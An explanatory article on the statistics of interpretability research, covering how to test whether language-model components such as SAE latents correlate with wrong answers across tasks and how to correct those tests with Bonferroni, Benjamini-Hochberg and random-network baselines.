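# Cross-task consistency as evidence for shared features in neural networks, and how to correct it for multiple comparisons

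## What does it mean for a component to track an outcome across tasks?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Much of this work concerns language models, which continue a text by predicting its next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can record every intermediate number that such a model computes, but they usually have little idea which ones matter. A common approach is to choose an outcome, such as whether the model answered a question wrongly, and search for an internal part whose activity rises or falls with it. When the same part does so in several tasks, researchers often take this as evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how many parts they searched and what else the tasks have in common.

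### Components and their activations

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. A component is any internal part of the model that a researcher tests, and its activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

The most familiar component is the neuron. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, define it through the feed-forward block that each layer contains:

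$$a = f(xK^\top + b_1), \qquad \text{output} = aV + b_2$$

Here $x$ is the input vector for one token, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. The $i$-th entry of $a$ is the activation of neuron $i$, so each neuron has one activation per token. (Some authors use "neuron" for a single coordinate of the model's token vectors instead, which makes counts hard to compare between papers.) Individual neurons can be specific. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists neurons that matter when a model matches a verb to a singular or plural noun. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages, and neuron 10537 in layer 29 is active just before forms of the word "be".

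An attention head is the component that moves information from one token's position to another's. Its output is a vector $x$, so we have to reduce it to a single number before we can correlate it with an outcome. The usual way is to choose a direction, which is a vector $v$ in activation space, and take the dot product $v \cdot x$. A direction can also be the component we test. A readout is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to predict the outcome from activations, and its weights give one such direction.

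The fourth kind of component, the latent, is used because neurons are often hard to interpret. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by assigning the features to overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to separate these features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes a version in which an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from $z$. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total activity in $z$, which keeps most entries of $z$ at or near zero on any given input. Each entry is a latent, and many latents correspond to recognisable things such as a particular word or a grammatical structure.

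This leaves a researcher with many candidates. Heads are the least numerous. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) counts 672 in Gemma-2-9B and 1,600 in Qwen3-14B, two mid-sized open models. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, or 348,160 in total, and *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) passed all of them to one readout. For Llama-3.1-8B, a published set of SAEs offers 32,768 latents at each of 32 layers, a total that *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 1.05 million. That is too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have to screen them automatically first.

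### From a table of activations to a correlation

Take a case that is imaginary but close to published practice. A researcher has one SAE with 32,768 latents and three question-answering tasks: general trivia, biomedical questions and questions that people typed into a search engine. Each task has 2,000 questions. The outcome is "the answer was wrong", coded 1 for wrong and 0 for right. For every task the researcher builds a table with one row per question, one column per latent and a last column for the outcome. With invented numbers, the top of one table might look like this:

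| Question | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | … | Latent 32,768 | Answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.3 | … | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | … | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.1 | … | 0.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | … | 0 | 0 |

The three tables have the same latents as columns and entirely different questions as rows. A latent has an activation at every token, but each cell holds only one number, so we have to choose how to summarise the activations. Patel and colleagues use the activation at the final token of the prompt. *CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025), which presents a method for changing a model's behaviour through SAE latents, uses the highest activation over the tokens that the model generates. Under the final-token rule, a latent that is active only in the middle of questions would have a column of zeros, and no test could link it to an outcome.

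For each latent $z$ and outcome $y$, the researcher then computes the Pearson correlation, the same statistic that Cho and colleagues use to rank latents:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}}$$

$r$ lies between −1 and 1. A positive $r$ means that the latent tends to be more active on questions the model gets wrong than on those it gets right, and a negative $r$ means the opposite. For a direction, the sign is partly a convention because reversing the vector reverses the sign, so comparing signs between tasks only makes sense if the vector stays the same.

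With a yes-or-no outcome the formula has a simpler reading. Write $q$ for the share of wrong answers, $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the latent's mean activation on wrong and right answers, and $s$ for its standard deviation over all the questions. The covariance equals $q(1-q)(m_1 - m_0)$, and so

$$r = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

For a single latent, then, the correlation and the difference in class means differ only by a scale factor. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) also notes this. The two can still rank latents differently, because the correlation divides by each latent's own spread. A latent with rare but very large spikes may have a large gap in means but a modest $r$. The correlation also depends on how often the model is wrong on a task. The factor $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ is 0.5 when the model gets half the questions wrong and about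 0.22 when it gets 5% wrong, so the same standardised gap in means gives less than half the correlation on the easier task.

Suppose that the model gets 30% of the trivia questions wrong, and that some latent averages 0.8 on those and 0.5 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then $r = 0.2 \times 0.458$, or about 0.09. Is that anything? The null hypothesis is that the correlation would be exactly zero if the researcher could test every question of this kind, and a latent for which this holds is a null component in that task. The p-value is the probability that a null component would show a correlation at least this far from zero, in either direction, in a sample of this size. The textbook calculation converts $r$ into

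$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

which for 2,000 questions comes to about 4.1, and the p-value to about 0.00004. "Tracks the outcome" means that the null hypothesis is false for the component in the task concerned, and a small p-value is the evidence for it.

A small p-value is weak evidence that a correlation is large, though. With 2,000 questions, a correlation of 0.044 reaches the conventional 0.05 cut-off, but a latent with that correlation accounts for only about 0.2% of the variation in the outcome. The p-value is also only approximate here, because SAE activations are mostly zeros with occasional large values, which fits the assumptions of the formula above poorly. Patel and colleagues use a rank-based test (the Mann-Whitney U test) instead. Another option is to shuffle the outcome column many times and measure how large a correlation arises by chance.

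Their study is probably the closest published match to the imaginary case, at least for the test within a single task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B about 7,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and compared the model's confident wrong answers with its confident correct ones. A latent counted as associated with error if it was more active on the wrong answers, with p < 0.05. After they set aside latents that were also associated with the model's uncertainty, 255 remained. They state that they did not formally correct for the number of tests.

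### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose latent 2 has a clearly positive correlation with wrong answers in all three tasks. Concluding from this that the tasks share a feature requires several inferences, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Step | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| The component tracks the outcome in task A, in task B and in task C | What does it take to show that a component matters in every task? |
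| The tasks differ on the surface, and no irrelevant property that they share explains the agreement | What besides a shared feature can produce the same correlation in every task? |
| Chance does not explain the agreement | How many components will correlate with an outcome by chance? How does false-discovery correction decide which correlations to report? How much does agreement in sign add? How is overlap between the components found in different tasks tested? |
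| Therefore the component carries something common to the tasks | Can tasks share a direction without sharing components? Does a consistent correlation show that the model uses the component? |

This is an inference to the best explanation, and the premises support it by ruling out other explanations. Chance is a serious alternative because the researcher looked at 32,768 latents and reported the ones that passed. Irrelevant properties could also explain the result, and more data will not rule them out. If the model makes more mistakes on long questions, any latent that is active on long questions will correlate with error in trivia, biomedicine and web search, and the correlation will be real each time. Choosing tasks that look different helps because they share fewer incidental properties, but it can't solve the problem completely, since three question-answering tasks will always share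 something about length, difficulty or the form of the answer.

Cho and colleagues' results may include an example of this. They selected latents that correlated with correct answers on MMLU and amplified them while Gemma-2 2B worked on MMLU-Pro, a related benchmark. Accuracy rose from 14.00% to 19.67%, compared with 17.56% using latents selected on MMLU-Pro itself. But both benchmarks are multiple-choice, and Cho and colleagues describe the latents they found for multiple-choice tasks as structured-output features. The model's answers were also unconstrained in this experiment, and its 14.00% accuracy without amplification was less than half of the 30.40% in their main results. So a fair part of the gain may come from the model putting its answer in the right form, which is common to the two tasks but which few people would call shared knowledge.

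The premises can also all be true while the conclusion is false, at least if "something common" means one feature. A component that responds to two unrelated things might correlate with error in trivia because it is active on obscure surnames, and in biomedicine because it is active on chemical formulas. This should be less likely with SAEs than with neurons, but it seems worth checking which inputs activate the component most strongly in each task separately.

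### Three claims that "shared" can make

The weakest claim is that the tasks share a component, meaning that the same latent, neuron or head passes the test in each task. The comparison of columns measures this directly. For an attention head, this claim is quite weak because the head's output is a vector, which may vary along one direction in trivia and another in biomedicine.

Tasks share a direction if wrong answers shift the activations the same way in each task. The natural test is to train a readout on one task and apply it to another. A direction can mix thousands of components, so tasks may share one even if separate searches select different neurons for each task. Cavus and colleagues found readouts that transferred above chance between two datasets that had no selected neurons in common.

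The strongest claim is that the component plays the same causal role in every task, so that changing its activation always changes the output in the same way. Correlation alone cannot establish this. Guo and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Let an activation have two coordinates that always hold the same value, and let the output depend only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly on any number of tasks, and a readout on it implies that raising it by one unit raises the output by one unit, but the true effect is zero. Something like this seems to occur in real models. When Patel and colleagues switched off 137 of their error-associated latents in Llama one at a time, accuracy changed by an average of −0.03%. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similar pattern for correctness information shared across models rather than tasks. Removing it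 changed only 1.5% of predictions, or 5.5% on questions that most of the models answered correctly.

Mohapatra and Bassett document a subtler failure, in which a component has an effect under both tasks but the effect differs. They gave models three facts about a small network of points A, B and C, such as whether an arrow leads from A to B, and changed only the instruction. Under one instruction the model had to say whether a path runs from A through B to C, and under the other whether an arrow leads straight from A to C. They then nudged an early attention head along a fixed direction and measured the response in later heads. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the early head's effect on a second head went from −0.0145 under the path instruction to 0.001 under the other (in standard deviations of response per standard deviation of nudge), while its effect on a third head more than doubled. The two tasks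 share this head in the sense that it has an effect under both, but saying so would be misleading if it implied that the effect is the same.

### Skill neurons

Wang and colleagues made an early and unusually thorough cross-task comparison in their work on what they named skill neurons. They used RoBERTa-base, a language model from 2019, and seven classification tasks: three on sentiment, two on whether one text supports or answers another, and two on topic. For each task, they added a few trainable vectors in front of the input and left the model's own weights unchanged. They computed each neuron's average activation at those added positions, treated any activation above that average as a prediction of one label, and measured how often the prediction was right. They scored each neuron by the larger of its accuracy and one minus its accuracy, so a neuron that was nearly always wrong scored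 as well as one that was nearly always right. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the best single neuron reached 91.6%, compared with 91.8% for the whole model with its added vectors.

They then ranked all the neurons by score in each task and found that the rankings agreed more between tasks of the same type than between tasks of different types. Adding random noise to the top-ranked neurons for a tweet-sentiment task hurt accuracy on that task much more than adding it to randomly chosen neurons. Adding noise to the neurons that ranked highest on the other two sentiment tasks also hurt accuracy more than adding it to the top neurons from unrelated tasks. Many later papers lack this combination of a correlation, a comparison across tasks and a causal test. The scoring rule discards the sign, however, so a neuron could rank high in two tasks even if its sign differed between them. Wang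 and colleagues list the study's narrow scope as a limitation, since it covered only one model, English text, classification tasks and feed-forward neurons.

Later studies used the same basic method but changed the outcome from a property of the input to the model's own behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or getting an answer wrong. Many also searched SAE latents instead of neurons, which makes the pool of candidates even larger. One of Wang and colleagues' checks suggests why the size of the pool matters. When they ran the same search on a network with random weights, the best neuron classified IMDB film reviews with 58.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They cite earlier work showing that random networks can contain predictive parts by luck. Picking the best of so many neurons may also explain some of the gap.

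## How many components will correlate with an outcome by chance?

A p-value cut-off of 0.05 lets through about one null component in twenty. If none of the 32,768 latents in the imaginary study were related to wrong answers, about 1,638 of them (32,768 × 0.05) would still pass in each task. A cut-off of 0.001 would let through about 33. The latent in the trivia example had a correlation of 0.09 and a p-value of 0.00004. A search of this size should turn up about 1.3 null latents with a p-value that small, so the result is less convincing than it would be from a single test.

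The actual count can be lower, because latents that are inactive on every sampled question can't pass. If only 8,000 latents were active often enough to test, about 400 null latents would pass. Patel and colleagues reported 255 error-associated latents, but that number isn't directly comparable with 1,638. They measured activations at one token, where many latents were probably inactive, and the 255 are what remained after a further filter.

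### The largest chance correlation

With $n$ examples, the correlation of a null component is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. We can therefore work with $z = r\sqrt{n}$, which is roughly a standard normal variable. The probability that $z$ lands further from zero than some value falls off approximately as $e^{-z^2/2}$, so among $m$ independent null components we expect about $m\,e^{-z^2/2}$ beyond that value. Setting this number to one and solving for $z$ gives $\sqrt{2 \ln m}$, and so the largest correlation should be about

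$$|r|_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{n}}$$

For 32,768 latents, the formula gives 0.32 with 200 examples, 0.10 with 2,000 and 0.07 with 4,096. It slightly overestimates the largest correlation because it ignores smaller factors in the tail probability. A more careful calculation gives a median of about 0.30 for 200 examples and 0.066 for 4,096.

*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) proves a more exact version. For independent components and large samples, $n$ times the square of the largest chance correlation has approximately the same distribution as the largest of $m$ squared standard normal variables. The paper's motivating example is a dataset with 47,292 measurements of gene activity from only 90 people. With that many measurements and people, the formula above predicts that some unrelated measurement will correlate with the outcome at about 0.49.

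The largest chance correlation depends much more on the number of examples than on the number of components, $m$, which appears only inside a logarithm. With 200 examples, searching all 1.05 million latents in the Llama set instead of 32,768 raises the largest chance correlation only from 0.32 to 0.37, while collecting four times as many examples halves it.

Combining components increases the chance correlation. According to the same theorem, the squared chance correlation for the best combination of a few components is roughly the sum of their separate squared correlations. For example, the best five of 32,768 null latents, selected on 2,000 questions, give a combined correlation of about 0.20 on those questions. A readout therefore needs testing on questions that were not used to choose or fit it.

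The formula also assumes that $r$ is roughly normal, which is badly wrong for latents that are rarely active. Suppose a model gets 5% of 2,000 questions wrong, and a latent is equally active on two questions and silent on the rest. The chance that the model got both of those questions wrong is about 1 in 400. If it did, $r$ is 0.14, and the textbook calculation gives a p-value below one in a billion. Among 1,000 such latents, we should expect two or three to exceed the 0.10 that the formula predicts. Shuffling the outcome column gives the right p-value here, and leaving out latents that are active on very few questions avoids the problem.

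### When components are correlated with each other

Components are rarely independent. Two latents may both be active on medical vocabulary, and the researcher tests every latent against the same outcome column. *Data Reuse and the Long Shadow of Error* (Dale, Rodu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar situation, in which many researchers test hypotheses on one shared dataset. For $C$ tests of true null hypotheses at cut-off $\alpha$, the expected number of false positives is $C\alpha$ however the tests depend on each other. The variance of that number is $C\alpha(1-\alpha)$ if the tests are independent and $C^2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ if they always agree. *Statistical tests for the intersection of independent lists of genes* (2012) makes the same point about genes, whose correlation leaves the mean count unchanged but can multiply its variance.

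For 32,768 null latents, the standard deviation of the number that pass is about 39 if the latents are independent and about 7,100 if they are all copies of one another, since copies all pass together 5% of the time and otherwise none pass. A correlation of only 0.1 between every pair of latents would raise the standard deviation from 39 to about 530. If 2,500 latents pass, that is 22 standard deviations above the expected 1,638 under independence but only 1.6 under this weak correlation, which is not enough to conclude that hundreds of them are real.

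The largest chance correlation changes much less. Fan and colleagues simulated 1,000 variables, half of which had correlations of 0.8 with each other, and found that the dependence did not seem to matter much. This is partly because the largest chance correlation depends on the logarithm of the number of variables. If the 32,768 latents behaved like a tenth as many independent ones, the largest chance correlation at 200 examples would fall only from 0.32 to 0.28.

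Correlation between latents also makes false positives cluster. If the model happens to get an unusual number of questions about rare diseases wrong in one sample, every latent that is active on disease names may pass the test together. A researcher could easily count ten related latents on the list as ten pieces of evidence, even though they all passed because of the same chance excess of errors.

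### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Brain imaging researchers faced this problem earlier. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal during a task. *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They tested 8,064 voxels for a stronger signal during the photographs than during rest. At an uncorrected cut-off of 0.001, 16 voxels passed, and several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. When they controlled either the false discovery rate or the probability of any false positive, no voxel passed, even at a lenient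 level of 0.25.

Chance alone predicts about eight voxels, so 16 is somewhat high. Correlation between neighbouring voxels may account for this, because it makes unusually large counts more common. In the journal version of their paper, Bennett and colleagues attribute that correlation partly to the signal and partly to the smoothing that researchers apply before testing. They also did not correct for correlation between successive scans, and this can make p-values too small. The journal version also includes their warning that if researchers select voxels for their high correlation, the correlation they then report will be inflated, because luck helped the voxels to qualify. The correlation reported for the best latent out of 32,768 will be inflated for the same reason.

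Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, built a counterpart for language models. They gave BERT, an early transformer, random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. They summarised each layer's activations by their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether each component in each layer correlated with the sentiment of the sentence. Without correction, some of the correlations were significant. A readout trained on the untrained network's activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

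Suppose, for illustration, that the search covered 50 principal components in each of 12 layers, for a total of 600 tests. At a significance cut-off of 0.05, about 30 tests would pass by chance, and with 300 sentences a correlation of 0.11 would be enough to pass. Dividing the cut-off by the number of tests would raise the required correlation to about 0.22. Méloux and colleagues expect the correlations from the search to fail such a correction.

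No correction for multiple comparisons will remove the readout's success, because the association it relies on is real. A random network still passes on information about its input. The word "terrible" enters as the same random vector each time, and the layers transform that vector without erasing all trace of it. Averaging over a sentence therefore leaves a rough record of its words, and a readout can learn which traces go with negative reviews. The null hypothesis that the activations are unrelated to sentiment is false, so a good test should reject it, but rejecting it doesn't show that training gave the network a representation of sentiment. The same mechanism may explain part of the 58.0% accuracy that Wang and colleagues found for the best neuron in their own random network.

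### Testing against random networks

Méloux and colleagues propose using random networks as the null. The researcher chooses a statistic $T$, such as a readout's accuracy on held-out sentences, and computes it for the trained network. The researcher then randomises the weights $B$ times, repeats the whole procedure on each random network and calculates

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

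where the numerator counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100.

They tried this on three readout tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, they averaged the activations over each of 1,000 IMDb sentences. Every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks tended to grow in later layers, and a more sensitive test might detect it.

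For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, Méloux and colleagues used 500 sentences and a readout on each token. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. They stress that the other layers may still contain this information, since the token's identity already provides much of it.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random baseline kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly and clearly beat the random baseline in the final layers. This seems like good evidence that the trained layers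 add something, but comparing the readout only with guessing would have overstated their contribution, because the token vectors already contained a lot of the location information.

At a cut-off of 0.05, up to one random network in twenty would pass a test against networks with all their weights randomised, so Méloux and colleagues seem to go slightly too far when they write that this null leaves no dead-salmon artefacts. The test is harder to apply when searching many components, because reaching a p-value of 0.05 divided by 32,768 would take about 655,000 random networks. Also, nothing in a random network corresponds to latent 2 of the trained one. It is more practical to run the entire search on each random network, record its best correlation and compare the trained network's best with those. For SAE latents, this would mean training a new SAE on each random network, which takes a lot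 of compute. Shuffling the outcome labels takes far less, but it only tests for chance and would not rule out a result like the readout's success on the random BERT.

Their paper sorts interpretability failures into four modes, which apply to a search for shared latents roughly as follows:

- Estimation error comes from having limited data. The chance correlations in the random BERT are an example, and more sentences or a proper correction would deal with them.
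- Misspecification means that no explanation of the permitted kind fits well. A search over single latents will fail in this way if the network represents the outcome only through a combination of many.
- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The two identical coordinates in Guo and colleagues' counterexample are a case of this.
- A mismatch between estimand and claim occurs when the researcher measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another. Treating a readout's accuracy as evidence of learned computation is a mismatch of this kind.

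Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the common cause of the field's problems. For component searches, this view may understate the role of ordinary estimation error, which can produce over a thousand false positives even without the other three modes. They exempt exploratory work from their framework, and a screen of latents could reasonably count as exploratory if the researcher then tests the latents that pass on new data.

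### Interpretable latents in random transformers

When a latent passes the screen, researchers often check it by reading the text that activates it. A latent with a clear meaning seems less likely to have passed by chance. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to discount this check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model explain what activated each of 100 latents per SAE, then measured how well a model could use the explanation to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones.

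The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the smaller models showed a clearer gap. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell to near chance. So the latents in random transformers seem to depend on each word having a consistent vector, as does the readout on the random BERT. Heap and colleagues suggest that language has a sparse structure, since most words and concepts appear rarely, and that random layers preserve or even amplify it. Their experiments with small artificial networks offer some support for both possibilities but do not show which matters more.

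One of their measurements did separate trained networks from random ones, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They calculated how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In random networks, most of the activation tended to fall on one or a few tokens at every layer, whereas in trained networks the spread increased in later layers. A researcher who finds a latent that correlates with wrong answers in trivia, biomedicine and web search can make the same measurement. If the latent is active only on the word "not", a random network could probably contain a similar latent, and its agreement across the three tasks may reflect little more than shared vocabulary.

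## How does false-discovery correction decide which correlations to report?

A cut-off of 0.05 would let through about 1,638 of 32,768 null latents, so the researcher in the imaginary study needs a stricter one. How strict it should be depends on which mistakes she can tolerate. Suppose that a search reports $R$ components, of which $V$ are null. Statisticians usually control one of two error rates:

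$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1), \qquad \text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that the list contains any false positives. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false positives on the list, with an empty list counted as zero. Controlling the FWER makes sense if one false positive would be a serious problem, for example because the researcher plans to spend months studying a single attention head. The FDR is usually the better choice for a screen, since later tests can remove some of the false positives.

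The FDR is the average share of false positives over many hypothetical repetitions of the search, so an FDR of 0.05 doesn't mean that 95% of a particular list is real. For example, suppose all the latents are null and are copies of one another, so that they pass together or not at all. If they pass in 5% of repetitions, the FDR is 0.05, even though every list with anything on it is entirely false. Hemerik (2026) notes in *Multiple Testing* that an FDR of 0.05 does imply that the probability that at least half of the list is false is at most 10%.

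### Ten p-values and four lists

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH), which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. The example below uses invented p-values for ten latents, sorted from smallest to largest, with a target FDR of 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | BH line | Estimated false share | Methods that report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1.0% | no correction, BH, Bonferroni, Benjamini-Yekutieli |
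| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 2.0% | no correction, BH, Bonferroni |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | 5.7% | no correction, BH |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 4.5% | no correction, BH |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 4.8% | no correction, BH |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 6.8% | no correction |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 8.6% | none |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 25% | none |
| 9 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 61% | none |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 90% | none |

Without correction, six latents pass. If all ten were null and independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

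The Bonferroni method controls the FWER by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests, which gives 0.005 here, so it reports two latents. Each null latent has at most a 0.5% chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%, however they depend on each other. Holm's method relaxes the cut-off slightly after each latent it reports. It never reports fewer latents than Bonferroni, but here it also stops at two, because the third p-value is not below the relaxed cut-off of 0.00625.

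BH compares the $i$-th smallest of $m$ p-values with a line that rises with rank:

$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the target FDR. It finds the last rank at which the p-value is on or below the line and reports everything up to that rank. In the example this is rank 5, so BH reports five latents. The third is among them even though its p-value of 0.017 is above its own line of 0.015.

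The fourth column of the table explains this apparent oddity. At a cut-off of $t$, we expect at most $mt$ null latents to pass. Dividing this by the number of latents that actually pass gives a rough estimate of the share of those that are null. Three latents pass at a cut-off of 0.017, and we expect at most 0.17 null ones, so the estimate is 5.7%. Raising the cut-off to 0.018 barely changes the expected number of null latents, but a fourth latent now passes, so the estimate falls to 4.5%. BH uses the largest cut-off that keeps the estimate at or below 5%.

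Whether BH reports a latent therefore depends on the other latents' p-values. The latent in the trivia example had a p-value of 0.00004. Bonferroni would not report it in a search of 32,768 latents, where the cut-off is about 0.0000015. BH would report it if about 27 latents had p-values at least that small, because we expect only 1.3 by chance, which is just under 5% of 27.

All these methods need valid p-values. Textbook p-values can be far too small for latents that are rarely active, and BH would report those latents. Shuffling the outcome column avoids this but gives coarse p-values. With 1,000 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, so in a search of 32,768 latents, BH could report nothing unless at least 655 reached that minimum. An option that needs less computation is to record the largest correlation in each shuffle and report only latents whose correlations exceed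 95% of these maxima. This controls the FWER with about a thousand shuffles and accounts for the correlations between latents. It works best after the researcher has removed the rarely active latents, which would otherwise produce many of the largest values.

### When the tests depend on each other

BH controls the FDR if the null p-values are independent of each other and of the non-null p-values. The FDR is then $q$ times the share of components that are null. In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed that BH also controls the FDR under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a small p-value for one null component must not make small p-values for the other components less likely. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) describes this condition as typical of brain imaging.

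For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, it is enough that no null component's statistic is negatively correlated with any other. A search over latents often violates this condition. A latent for medical vocabulary and a latent for sport are rarely active on the same question, which makes their correlation slightly negative. The tests are also usually two-sided, since the researcher doesn't know in advance whether a latent will be more or less active on wrong answers.

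*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample with correlated two-sided tests, in which the FDR exceeds 0.0104 at a target of 0.01. For about twenty years, many statisticians had believed that BH controlled the FDR for two-sided tests with any pattern of correlation. GPT-5.6 Pro, a language model, produced the proof, and Dobriban checked it. In the example, one hidden factor affects every test and pushes the null statistics and the real signals in opposite directions. When the factor is extreme on one side, many null statistics land far from zero while the real signals get stronger. The stronger signals raise the BH cut-off just when the null p-values are unusually small.

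The excess in that example is tiny, but Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, constructs examples where it is larger. At a target of 0.05, the FDR in these examples reaches 0.063 for two-sided tests and 0.081 for one-sided tests, and the worst case might be higher.

A much higher ceiling comes from Benjamini and Yekutieli's paper, which shows that under any dependence at all the FDR is at most $q$ multiplied by

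$$H_m = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$$

This sum is about 2.9 for ten tests and 11.0 for 32,768. The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure therefore runs BH with $q/H_m$ in place of $q$, which guarantees an FDR of at most $q$. In the ten-latent example, the thresholds become 0.0017 for the first latent and 0.0034 for the second, so only the first passes.

For 32,768 latents, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure amounts to running BH at level 0.0046, which raises the required correlation moderately. With 2,000 questions, a latent that would be alone on the list needs a correlation of about 0.117 instead of 0.107. The procedure loses more power when there are many weak signals. If BH reports 1,000 latents, the weakest has a correlation of about 0.071, whereas Benjamini-Yekutieli would drop every latent below 0.085 and probably some above it. *Conditional calibration for false discovery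 rate control under dependence* (2020) describes this loss of power as substantial.

For correlated two-sided tests of 32,768 latents at a target of 0.05, the worst-case FDR of plain BH is between 0.063 and 0.55. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, narrow the gap for tests whose correlation fades with the distance between their positions in the list, using a ceiling that does not grow with the number of tests. This ceiling doesn't help here because latents have no natural order, and in the cases that Shang and Guo calculate with every component null, it is about 15 times the target, higher than the 11 times that gives 0.55. Hemerik writes that BH often controls the FDR in practice, especially with two-sided tests, and the known failures need a fairly contrived arrangement of signals. Plain BH therefore seems a reasonable default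 for a screen, with the stricter version as a check on any latent that an important conclusion depends on.

### What belongs in the family of tests

Every correction needs a value for $m$, and 32,768 is often too small. The family of tests, the set over which the error rate is supposed to hold, should include every test the researcher would have reported if it had come out well.

Suppose she searches all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which together have 1.05 million latents. She also tries two outcomes (wrong answers and expressed uncertainty) and three ways of summarising a latent's activations (the final token, the maximum and the mean). That makes about 6.3 million tests. With 2,000 questions, the correlation required of a single latent under Bonferroni is 0.107 for one layer, 0.122 for all layers and 0.129 for all 6.3 million tests. Correcting for every test therefore raises the required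 correlation by only about a fifth, even though there are 192 times as many tests.

Analyses that the researcher tried and dropped belong in the family too. If she finds nothing with final-token activations, then switches to the maximum and finds 40 latents, correcting for the second search alone understates the number of chances she had. Readers usually can't make this correction because they don't know about the first search. Writing down the plan beforehand would help, as would setting aside some questions to test the final list.

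Pooling all layers into one BH analysis can produce misleading results for individual layers. Suppose two layers have 32,768 latents each, with 1,000 strongly associated latents in the first and only null latents in the second. The strong associations raise the shared cut-off to about 0.0008, which lets through about 26 null latents from each layer. The overall false share is about 5%, as intended, but every latent reported from the second layer is false. Running BH on each layer separately would protect the second layer, but writing only about the layers with results raises the risk of false findings. With 32 independent layers and no real associations, the chance of reporting latents from at least one layer would be about 80%. It is sensible to control the error rate at the level of the claim. If the paper will draw conclusions about individual layers, that means controlling the error rate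 within each layer and correcting for the number of layers.

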